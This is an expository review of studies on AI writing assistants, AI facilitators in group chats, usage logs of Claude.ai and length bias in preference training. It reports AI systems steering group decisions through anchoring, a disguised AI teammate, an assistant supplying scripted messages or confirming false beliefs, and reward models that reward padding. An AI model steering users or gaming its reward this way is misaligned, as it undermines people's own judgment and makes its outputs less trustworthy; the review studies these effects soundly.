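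Writers also differ in which parts of the work they want to control. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues interviewed 15 writers for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025). They found that those who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to own the planning, while creative writers cared more about controlling the wording and revision. A suggested paragraph could therefore save a researcher tedious work but take away the part a novelist enjoys most.

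The best reason to care about ownership, even for a routine letter, is that people who feel less responsible for a text may check it less carefully, and the woman is the one who will have to deal with a wrong starting date. This effect is plausible but largely untested. Dhillon and colleagues found about as many spelling mistakes with suggestions as without, but spelling mistakes are only a crude indication of how carefully people read. Joshi and Vogel average responsibility with three other feelings, so their scores can't settle the question either.

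It is even less clear that a weaker feeling of ownership goes with a loss of reasoning. Stanković and colleagues point out that the essay writers may have felt less like authors because they had in fact written less. Someone who types three nouns and gets a story is right not to feel like its author, but may still be able to write one.

A strong feeling of ownership doesn't prove that people thought independently either. Style matching increased that feeling even though it also added more AI text, and most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that biased suggestions had shifted their views.

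The experiments on skill measured how well people did alone but not whether they felt the work was theirs, while most of the ownership experiments did the reverse. A study could measure both by randomly giving writers suggestions either in their own style or in a generic one, then asking them a day later to defend their essay against a new objection without rereading the essay. If suggestions in their own style made writers feel more like authors but didn't help them defend the argument, designers would have little reason to treat a feeling of ownership as a sign that users are still thinking for themselves.

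## Group discussions with an AI participant

When several people share a chat with an AI, its messages take attention from other people's messages and from each reader's own thoughts. A talkative AI might crowd everyone out, or it might draw in someone who would otherwise stay silent.

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), a study by Woolley and colleagues of groups without AI, reported that groups tended to do better across a range of tasks when their members took more equal turns in conversation. This was a correlation, and Bates and Gupta (2017) found no support for it. They concluded that a group's results depend mainly on how able its members are. Equal turns may still matter for fairness, even if they don't improve performance.

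### Five minutes to divide the money

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 879 participants divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Participants met in groups of three by text chat for three rounds, with three different charities each time. In each round, members split a budget alone, discussed it for five minutes, then split it again alone. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the real donations.

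In the first study, 68 groups had a different AI facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini, all fast models from 2025. Each model had only a short instruction to help the group settle on an exact split. In the second study, 225 groups had one round without AI and two with Gemini, which followed different instructions each time. As a "summarization" facilitator, it recapped people's views. As a "principles" facilitator, it stepped in only at signs of trouble, such as a member staying quiet or the group agreeing without giving reasons.

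To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{300\alpha+100}{4}$$

*D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two members' figures for the same charity. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine figures. With three people and three charities, the score is the percentage of the variation in those nine figures that lies between charities rather than between people.

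One group came to the chat with these splits between ocean, orphan and rainforest charities: 50/25/25, 30/30/40 and 25/45/30. Each member had a different favorite, and the group's agreement score was about 2. It would have been 100 if all three had then adopted the 45/30/25 split that one of them proposed. The score depends more on whether members have the same favorites than on how close their splits are. Three people who choose 35/35/30, 35/30/35 and 30/35/35 score zero, although they never differ by more than five points on any charity.

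Facilitation didn't significantly improve agreement. Scores rose by an average of 28.9 points in rounds without AI, 31.8 with the summarization facilitator and 26.4 with the principles facilitator. At least half of the discussions without AI ended in complete agreement, which left little to improve. A facilitator might help more in a task with a real conflict of interest.

### Wordy facilitators and terse ones

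The table shows averages per discussion. The human figures are totals for all three members.

| Facilitator | Human messages | Human words | AI messages | AI words | AI's share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: Claude Haiku | 12.4 | 122 | 2.0 | 226 | 65% |
| First study: Gemini | 10.3 | 116 | 6.1 | 539 | 82% |
| First study: GPT-5 mini | 10.9 | 100 | 5.1 | 579 | 85% |
| Second study: none | 15.0 | 134 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
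| Second study: summarization | 14.0 | 128 | 4.3 | 186 | 59% |
| Second study: principles | 14.0 | 132 | 3.9 | 120 | 48% |

People sent fewer messages with the two wordier models than with Claude, which sent only two messages of about 113 words each. The order of the models was random, so the models themselves probably account for the difference, though they differ in more than how much they write. The effect on how many words people wrote was less consistent, since they wrote nearly as many with Gemini as with Claude.

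The AI's instructions also made a large difference. In the second study, the researchers told Gemini to keep each message to one to three sentences, and it wrote at most about a third as much as before. People then sent only one fewer message per discussion than without AI.

Participants liked Claude least as a facilitator. On a five-point scale for making the discussion productive, they gave Claude 3.1, Gemini 4.1 and GPT-5 mini 4.2. Yet they felt slightly more heard in Claude's rounds (4.3, against 4.1 for each of the others) and were just as satisfied with the outcome. They seem to have judged the facilitators by how much visible work each one did rather than by how well the discussion went.

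### Feeling included

In the second study, participants preferred having a facilitator to having none, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Ninety people who preferred the summarization facilitator gave reasons like it "made sure everyone was heard", as did 106 who preferred the principles facilitator. But participation was no more equal with a facilitator, as the variance in the number of messages per member was 2.2 without AI, 2.4 with the summarization facilitator and 2.1 with the principles facilitator.

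Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The evidence for this feeling of inclusion is weaker than the phrase suggests, because it comes from people explaining a preference afterwards. When participants rated, right after each round, how heard they had felt, the averages were 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more with AI, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust.

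The feeling may be partly accurate. When a facilitator repeats someone's point to the group, it acknowledges the point without that person having to send another message. Message counts don't measure this, but they do show that the facilitators didn't get the quieter members to say more.

### A shift in where the money went

Groups agreed about as much as before, but they may have agreed on different allocations. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarization facilitator. The average share for a charity was a third, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an average share.

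This was an exploratory analysis of nine charities, and it compared only people's final splits, so some of the gap could have existed before the discussions. The transcripts do show one way a facilitator could cause such a shift. In one discussion, Bear (the researchers gave everyone animal names) wanted 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans, while Alligator wanted nothing for orphans but was willing to change. Gemini repeated both splits. When Bear said that 50/50/0 would be fine too, Gemini put that split to the group three times, so the most extreme proposal became the one that everybody had to accept or oppose. Everyone accepted it within three minutes of the start. However, all three had already leaned towards animals, and Gemini had asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans.

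GPT-5 mini went further in another discussion. In its first full message, it offered three possible splits. One member picked the second, and the model then averaged those numbers with another member's. A figure that no person had proposed therefore became part of the negotiation. This can lead to anchoring, in which a number people have seen pulls their later choices towards it. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators can also create anchors by repeating one member's unusual proposal. The summarization facilitator was told not to suggest figures, but even a neutral recap has to mention some proposals before others.

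### Calling on people by name

An AI can get quiet people to contribute. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five a "hidden profile" task, in which no one can find the best answer alone. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The members' combined facts favored Eldoron, but each member received a selection that made Myloria look better. If one member stayed silent, the group could therefore miss a decisive fact.

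Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained human or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human and the AI had the same main instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator. The least active member contributed more, but the most active member did not. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator, 44% with the single message and 47% with a human facilitator.

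GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, with remarks such as "Red, we haven't heard from you". Human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs, and nearly a quarter of the facilitators never did. Addressing individual members more often is the most likely explanation for the difference, although the experiment didn't vary it separately. GPT-4o also wrote far more, averaging 79 words per message to the humans' nine.

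People didn't notice the improvement in their own participation. Their ratings of how much they had been able to contribute were high in every condition and didn't differ reliably between conditions. This is roughly the reverse of the charity experiment, where people talked about inclusion but the balance of messages stayed the same. Being named also had a downside for some participants, one of whom wrote that "it singled me out".

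Wider participation brought more facts into the discussion, but it didn't lead to better decisions. Only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had decided by counting the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen it. Most of the failure came after people had spoken, when groups gave more weight to facts about the city that each member had favored at the start.

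### An AI that supplies missing arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested ArgumentBot, a bot that contributes content. It joined ten-minute discussions among four or five people about using AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, it asked whether the group had considered an argument that nobody had mentioned, which it picked from a list based on a survey of 66 experts.

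The two experiments had 1,786 and 2,611 participants. When the bot appeared as a moderator, with or without an AI label, people mentioned 8 to 13% more distinct arguments, or between one and two more per group. The count excluded the bot's messages but included people's replies to them. Since the bot introduced up to three new arguments, the whole increase could have come from people discussing those.

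Vuk and colleagues report that the bot had no effect on how evenly people participated, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average, then used regression to compare these ratios between conditions. The ratios average 1 in every group, whether one of four people writes every comment (4, 0, 0 and 0) or all four write the same number (1, 1, 1 and 1).

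In the second experiment, people in groups with the bot felt that members had less equal opportunities to take part. The first experiment showed no such effect. The bot's messages didn't always fit the discussion, and with only ten minutes available, some people may have felt interrupted by them.

### A teammate that nobody knew was an AI

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, disguised GPT-5 as an ordinary group member instead of giving it the special role of facilitator. Groups of three had ten minutes to rank 12 items by their usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness. In 28 groups all three members were people, and in 64 one member was an AI with either a supportive or a contrarian manner. Participants correctly judged whether a teammate was human or AI less than 30% of the time.

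People in all three kinds of group sent similar numbers of messages, with medians between 10 and 12. On a scale where 1 means everyone writes the same amount, median equality was 0.87 in the human control groups, 0.89 with the supportive AI and 0.88 with the contrarian AI. The comparison is a little uneven because the control groups contained three people and the AI groups only two.

The software limited the AI's messages to keep it from dominating the discussion. About every 25 seconds, the AI had a 50% chance of posting, and it could never send more than three messages without a human reply. It sent 10 or 11 messages, about as many as a person. But it wrote about 180 words, compared with about 110 for a typical human, so limiting messages didn't fully equalize the amount of text.

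The supportive AI encouraged people to agree and combine ideas, while the contrarian one provoked more disagreement. Yan and colleagues also found that the quality of people's reasoning predicted how much their own rankings improved, but the amount they wrote did not. If that holds more widely, counting turns is a poor way to tell whether a discussion has helped its members think.

### Fewer posts without a reply

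In slower discussions, people may stop participating because nobody answers them. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) studied this in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, with 221 students in nine online threads over four days. The topic was light and drew many stories about Thanksgiving. Three threads had no AI, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with personas based on real Reddit users.

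Without AI, 63% of the students who posted received no reply. That share fell to 27% with generic agents and 21% with personas, mostly because the agents themselves replied. Students averaged about two comments each in every condition, but with generic agents they replied to each other less often, at 0.35 replies per person compared with 0.48 without AI.

The students' own posts covered a wider range of topics when an AI agent took part. Their average similarity was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 with either kind of agent (lower numbers mean more variety). This is surprising because AI agents were much more repetitive than people in the researchers' simulations. It may be because a reply to an individual post encourages that person to continue their own story. When a student described a dog eating the holiday meal, an agent asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner, and the student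 came back to say more.

There were only three threads of each kind, so one unusual thread could produce much of this difference. Ratings of feeling heard rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 7 with generic agents but stayed at 4.5 with personas, even though the persona threads had the fewest unanswered students. Generic agents asked questions more often, while persona agents nearly always talked about themselves. People may feel more heard when they are asked about their own story than when they are told someone else's.

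### How many of the members are AI

A single AI can dominate a group discussion by writing a lot, but several copies of the same model can also dominate by resembling each other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape in random pairs. After each of 40 rounds, partners saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar the descriptions were, so the group could gradually settle on shared wording.

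Agreement, measured by the average similarity of the final descriptions, was 0.695 in all-human groups. It was about 0.75 when agents made up 12.5% of the participants, 0.53 at a third, 0.59 at half, and 0.725 at three quarters. When there were few agents, they mostly adapted to the people, but when agents made up a third or more of the participants, people moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs.

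Some of the recovery results from how it was measured. When three quarters of the participants are agents, more than half of all possible pairs consist of two agents, and the agents used similar language from the start. The 12.5% condition included only three agents, which is weak evidence that a few agents help. The thresholds also depend on the model. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model for a third of the participants, agreement was 0.725 instead of 0.53.

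The change in wording is clearer. When agents made up a third of the participants, they already supplied 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. Groups with few agents settled on comparisons with familiar things, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with many agents listed triangles and squares. About 80% of expressions drew on a real-world likeness in groups with few agents, compared with 5% in groups with many. A group can therefore agree strongly on words that its human members would probably not have chosen.

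### Whom the AI addresses and what it adds

Participation changed most where the AI spoke to particular people, by naming a quiet member or answering an individual post. Such invitations don't always work. The principles facilitator in the charity experiment was also instructed to make room for quiet members, and it chose that response about 250 times in 225 discussions. GPT-4o addressed someone directly about five times per discussion. Its discussions were also twice as long, its groups were larger, and its quiet members knew things that nobody else did, whereas a quiet person in a group of three choosing between charities may simply agree with the others.

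The content an AI adds has a separate effect. ArgumentBot's arguments, Gemini's repeated splits and the agents' geometric words all seem to have carried over into what people said or chose. An AI told to encourage everyone equally can still influence the result by choosing which proposal to restate. Shorter messages would leave more room for other people but wouldn't remove that influence.

Getting someone to contribute more doesn't always make the discussion better for them either. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put one "junior" member in each of 24 groups with three "seniors" who held the opposite view. In one version, the junior could send objections privately to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe speaking up and were less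 satisfied. When the AI raised only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. Perhaps it is easier to join an argument someone else has started than to see one's own objection posted under another name.

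## What records of ordinary use show

Records of ordinary use show what people do when they decide for themselves what to ask and when to stop, whereas in most experiments researchers choose the task and the assistant. The records can show how common a pattern is, but not what causes it.

Two large studies of Claude.ai, Anthropic's website for its assistant Claude, seem to disagree about who is in control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who asked Claude what to text a romantic partner and apparently sent the answer word for word. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human led in 72% of conversations. Both studies used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models label each conversation and then summarize groups of similar ones, so researchers don't have to read private chats.

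### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

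A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Mild cases include a small factual error that Claude fails to correct, or a user who asks whether to send a message now.

| Potential to distort | Moderate | Severe | Moderate or severe | Severe only |
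|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI supports questionable beliefs | AI confirms delusions or invents information | About 0.5% | 0.076% |
| Value judgments | User regularly asks the AI for moral verdicts | User systematically hands over moral judgment | About 0.5% | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Actions | User hands over some significant decisions | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 0.9% | 0.01% to 0.076% |

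The severe rates come from 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. The combined rates are rough estimates based on the number of conversations the researchers sorted into groups (7,200, 7,883 and 13,172), and are correct only if these were all the moderate and severe cases from that week. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of potentially distorted beliefs every day.

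Small classifier errors matter a lot for events this rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as severe, the false alarms alone would exceed 0.076%. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. There was also some undercounting, because the smaller model that first screened the conversations missed a little over a tenth of the relevant ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

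### Scripts, regrets and masters

In one group of conversations, users kept asking what to say to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and the timing, such as "wait 3-4 hours", and users came back for the next instruction, often for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. (The quoted phrase comes from Clio's summaries, which illustrate the conversations without quoting them exactly.) Other users asked for complete breakup messages, interview answers and legal documents. Ready-made scripts were the most common way Claude might distort someone's actions, and personal relationships were the most common subject.

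Claude decided what the other person would hear and when, even though counting who started each exchange would suggest that these users were in control. Most users returned for help with each new step rather than handing over bigger and bigger decisions as the conversation went on, so Claude's influence came from many small answers.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, users said they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted or coached, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. Regret is also an imperfect sign of distortion, because people regret messages they wrote themselves, and a message that expresses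 someone's feelings accurately can still end a relationship.

Fewer users treated Claude as an authority. The researchers analyzed 539 conversations rated moderate or severe for this, about one in 2,800. Most often the user addressed Claude as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some of this was role-play, and in some of the flagged conversations the user instead required Claude to call *them* master.

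Signs of actual distortion were more common when users treated Claude as an authority. However, the same model rated both distortion and deference from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, and point out that people appropriately treat doctors as authorities.

### Higher ratings and an unexplained rise

The researchers applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when conversations showed signs of actual distortion in values or actions, probably because those signs often include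 regret.

Users may simply like getting what they asked for, such as a drafted text message. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it can't be explained by a difference between personal advice and programming, where users have good reason to click thumbs-down if the code doesn't run. The ratings don't show whether users would have preferred a reply that left more of the decision to them, because they had no such reply to compare. The preference matters partly because developers have used this kind of feedback to train assistants.

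Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with the sharpest rise around June 2025, though their share stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the subjects where such cases were most common.

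The people giving ratings may have changed instead. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users have a reason to click thumbs-down on a wrong answer, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common on the site. Users may also have grown more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations is right.

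### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues, at Stanford University, studied 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. They designed the labels, and Anthropic ran Clio and gave them totals for groups of conversations. To measure how much control people kept, they used the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

| Level | Classifier's definition | Share of conversations |
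|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task alone | 18.2% (with H2) |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input | 18.2% (with H1) |
| H3 | Equal partnership that does better than either alone | About 10% (with H5) |
| H4 | Human leads, and the AI requires human input to complete the task | 72% |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | About 10% (with H3) |

The AI did most or all of the work in 58.7% of conversations about creating presentations and 42.9% of those about creating spreadsheets, but only 4.2% of those about fixing household electronics and similar devices. Almost every kind of task included conversations at all five levels, so the task alone didn't determine how much work people handed over.

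The classifier defines the "human leads" level by what the AI needs in order to finish, not by who controls the conversation. In the researchers' example, from WildChat, a user pastes in some self-help advice and a long list of rules for how ChatGPT should behave, then asks for a complete step-by-step guide to knowing their authentic self. ChatGPT writes the entire guide, but the researchers still count the human as leading because the user supplied a lot of material and controlled the form of the answers.

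The same definition affects the comparison between tasks. Only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance fell into the two lowest levels, and Shao and colleagues describe this result as strong human control. But an assistant can't comment on a rash until the patient describes it, and the patient may then accept whatever it concludes.

### What people did with the answers

Shao and colleagues also compared how people used Claude's output at four levels of stakes. The lowest, "ephemeral", covers private tasks that are easy to undo, such as brainstorming. The highest covers tasks such as legal filings, where a mistake could have severe consequences. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56% were in the top two levels. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about ephemeral tasks, compared with 13% for high-stakes tasks.

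This suggests that people take more care when more depends on the answer, but the "direct use" label is rough. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a story about a battle, receives it and writes nothing more. This counts as direct use, though the user may have published the story, rewritten it or never read it. High-stakes conversations were also nearly twice as long as ephemeral ones (an average of 12.4 turns against 6.5), which gave users more chances to write something that would rule out the label. Some of the fall from 21% to 13% may therefore come from length, although people may also have written more because they were being careful.

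"Adapting" the output was the most common response at every level, but it can involve very little work. In another example, a user asks for a comic video script about "NK". The assistant writes one about North Korea, and the user replies, "NK as in Night King." The assistant then writes a new script, and the user counts as having adapted the first one.

Adapting rose from 46% on ephemeral tasks to 60% at the second-highest level of stakes, then fell to 52% on high-stakes tasks. Over that last step, the share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. In their results, Shao and colleagues interpret this as people examining the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The percentages fit both interpretations, because someone who asks for an explanation may be checking the answer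 or may only want to understand it before accepting it.

### Why both studies can be right

The figures are compatible. Even if no conversation appeared in more than one row of the distortion table, fewer than 2% of conversations would have had moderate or severe potential for any distortion, so the human could still have led in 72%.

The rate of moderate or severe cases also varied by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of conversations. An average across all of Claude.ai therefore substantially understates the risk for people who want personal advice.

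Shao and colleagues' sample also included personal subjects, but about a third of the conversations had no task with stakes to assess. The classifier's instructions assigned casual chat and questions with no deliverable to that group. A question about whether a boyfriend is being manipulative could easily be put there, and would then be left out of the comparison between ephemeral and high-stakes tasks.

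Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from their definitions. A user who asks Claude for one romantic message after another has to report the other person's reply each time. Because Claude can't continue without those replies, the conversation could count as human-led on the Human Agency Scale, but it could also be rated severe for potentially distorted actions. Similarly, health was among the riskiest subjects in one study and among those with the most human control in the other.

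Users' willingness to object also differed. Shao and colleagues found a difficulty or misunderstanding in 49.7% of conversations, and in 78.7% of those, users actively tried to fix it, for example by correcting Claude. Users rarely pushed back in the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found potential for distorted value judgments. However, many of the fixes in Shao and colleagues' study were practical, such as pasting in text from a link that Claude couldn't open, and someone who readily does that can still accept Claude's judgment about their marriage.

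### What transcripts leave out

Both studies cover one company's consumer chatbot, and people may use other assistants differently. Shao and colleagues also left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer tasks as an agent, so their figure of 18.2% probably understates how often people hand most of a task to Claude.

The researchers did little testing of their classifier. For each label, they compared its answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations and found 56% agreement at first. They then revised the instructions until its answers matched theirs on all ten. Because they used the same conversations to revise the instructions and to test them, the perfect score gives little idea of how often the classifier was wrong on Claude.ai. Privacy rules kept them from checking its answers there.

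Even a better classifier couldn't show what happened after the chat. If the woman with the job offer closes the window once she has her acceptance letter, the record looks the same whether she sends it, rewrites it or turns the job down. Neither study followed users from one conversation to the next, so neither shows whether someone who asked for a script in December was still asking for scripts in March.

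The private notes that participants wrote for ThoughtTrace fill part of this gap. Jin and colleagues had a language model rate how well each participant's next message conveyed their private reaction to a reply, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average rating was 2.0. The notes contained about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages revealed only 450.

One participant asked what to do in Paris and received a five-day itinerary of about 1,500 words. In private, they called it almost overwhelming. Their next message began "i meant to say" and asked for the top three things to do, as if the mistake had been theirs. Participants usually continued with the same task whatever they thought of the reply, so a follow-up request isn't good evidence that someone was satisfied. However, 72% of the private reactions were clearly positive, so hidden annoyance wasn't the norm.

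Jin and colleagues also had three leading AI models guess the reactions from the conversation, usually with the participant's next message included. The guesses scored an average of 2.54 out of 5 for similarity to the real notes, and some were too positive while others were too negative. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed that the participant who had wanted only a gym plan was happy with the added nutrition advice. Another participant had loved some quick meal ideas, but GPT-5.4 guessed that they were partly dissatisfied because they then mentioned having no microwave.

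Guessing someone's exact reaction is harder than recognizing a request for a legal document, so these scores aren't error rates for the Claude.ai studies. But classifying whether a user accepted an answer or just stopped typing requires a similar guess.

The private notes have limits too. Participants were paid volunteers, and knowing they would have to explain themselves may have made them think harder than usual. The notes also stop when the chat ends, and they mostly record what people thought of a reply, not whether they checked it. The participant who loved the meal ideas praised the answer as "detailed and organized" and liked that it included nutritional figures, but those comments don't show whether the participant checked the figures.

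## Why assistants give long answers and what developers have changed

In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, the assistant's median reply was about 43 times as long as the user's median message. One reason is preference training, in which developers train a model to produce the responses that human or AI raters prefer. Even a slight preference for longer replies among raters is enough to make the finished assistant write much more.

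### From a slight preference to a long reply

The classic form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. First, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a program that scores replies, to predict the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for changing its writing too much.

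A standard formula turns the scores of a long reply (*r*ₗ) and a short one (*r*ₛ) into a predicted choice:

$$P(\text{long reply wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_l-r_s)}}$$

Length gets in at the second step. Longer replies often contain more useful information, so they win somewhat more often, and a reply's length is much easier to detect than whether its advice is sound. Suppose the woman with the job offer could receive a good reply of 60 words or a padded one of 360, and the reward model has learned to add 0.3 points for every 100 words:

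| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 360 |
| Points for quality | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Length bonus | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| Total score | 2.18 | 2.48 |

On quality alone, the formula predicts that raters would choose the long reply 35% of the time. The bonus raises that to 57%, which reverses the ranking. Any bonus above 0.2 points per 100 words would also reverse it. Because the third step always favors the higher score, even a 57% preference can lead the assistant to write the long reply almost every time, and then to make it longer.

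Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *A Long Way to Go*, using small models that are long outdated. They used three collections of paired answers: answers to questions researched on the web, rated by people; answers to technical questions, rated by users' upvotes; and answers in dialogues, where a model had written one to be better than the other.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogues |
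|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between an answer's length and its reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For web questions, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward models learned and found that the models' confidence stayed low for most pairs of answers. Their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, even when that was wrong. The models had apparently learned to rely on length from a small number of easy examples.

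The researchers calculated the last row by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. The 2% figure is uncertain because the two sets of answers to web questions hardly overlapped in length. In a version of the training that kept the model closer to its original style, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On web questions, simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained with the full reward model. Length alone doesn't explain this preference. The length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect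 that the penalty for straying from the original model led the length-trained model to fill the extra space with description instead of repetition.

### Taking length back out

An obvious correction is to subtract points for length. In the job-offer example, a penalty of 0.2 points per 100 words would restore the right order, with 2.06 points for the short reply and 1.76 for the long one. A penalty of 0.5 would be too large, because the short reply would then outscore even an excellent 360-word reply worth 2.5 points for quality, by 1.88 to 1.78. Developers can't determine the right penalty from the data, because the scores don't separate points for quality from points for length.

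The corrections in the 2023 experiments worked unevenly. A length penalty made training fail on two of the three collections. Another method removed pairs of answers until longer and shorter answers won equally often. It worked very well for technical questions, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and simulated raters preferred them to the standard ones 57% of the time. For web questions, it left a reward model that was barely better than guessing, and for dialogues, the correlation with length hardly fell.

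Evaluations can reward length too, since many of them use a language model as the judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's win rate could rise from about 23% when they told it to be concise to about 64% when they told it to be verbose. Their correction estimates how often a model would win if its replies were as long as its opponent's. This removes a developer's reason to pad replies to improve a ranking. It doesn't determine how long a reply should be for a particular user, and two replies of equal length can leave the user with very different amounts of thinking to do.

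### Why a question scores badly

Raters who compare single replies also have little reason to choose a clarifying question, because a question hasn't yet given the user anything. Suppose someone asks for "a speech for Saturday", which could be for a wedding or a retirement party. The assistant can guess and write 400 words, or ask which it is in 20 words. Suppose also that a correct speech earns 1 point, every 100 words subtracts 0.1, and the guess is right half the time.

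If the score covers only the first reply, guessing earns an average of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points, and asking the question earns −0.02. If the score also covers the next reply, a right guess earns 0.6 and a wrong one earns 0.2 because the assistant has to write a second speech, for an average of 0.4. Asking the question leads to the right speech and earns 0.58. On these numbers, guessing is better only if the assistant guesses right more than 95% of the time. If having to answer the question annoys the user and lowers the score by another 0.1 points, the threshold falls to 70%.

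Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, turned this idea into a training method. They score a reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to:

$$\text{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_f\bigl[R^*(h+m+f)\bigr]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the reply, and *f* is a possible continuation. *R*\* scores the whole conversation, adding points for success at the task and for how interactive another model judges it to be, and subtracting points for the amount of text. MR, the multiturn-aware reward, is the average *R*\* over several continuations. Since real people can't continue thousands of conversations several times each, GPT-4o mini simulated the users.

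One simulated user asked for code to split a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote a program that also lowercased the text and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked for details such as which method to use. A judge scoring only the first reply for helpfulness rated the program higher. The multiturn reward was much higher for the questions, because they led to code that passed every test, whereas the user's corrections never fully fixed the first program.

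The gains across whole test sets were smaller. On hard mathematics problems, the trained model reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for the same small model when it was only instructed to ask questions. Conversations on those problems were also shorter, with the trained model writing about 2,400 tokens in each, compared with 3,400 for the untrained one.

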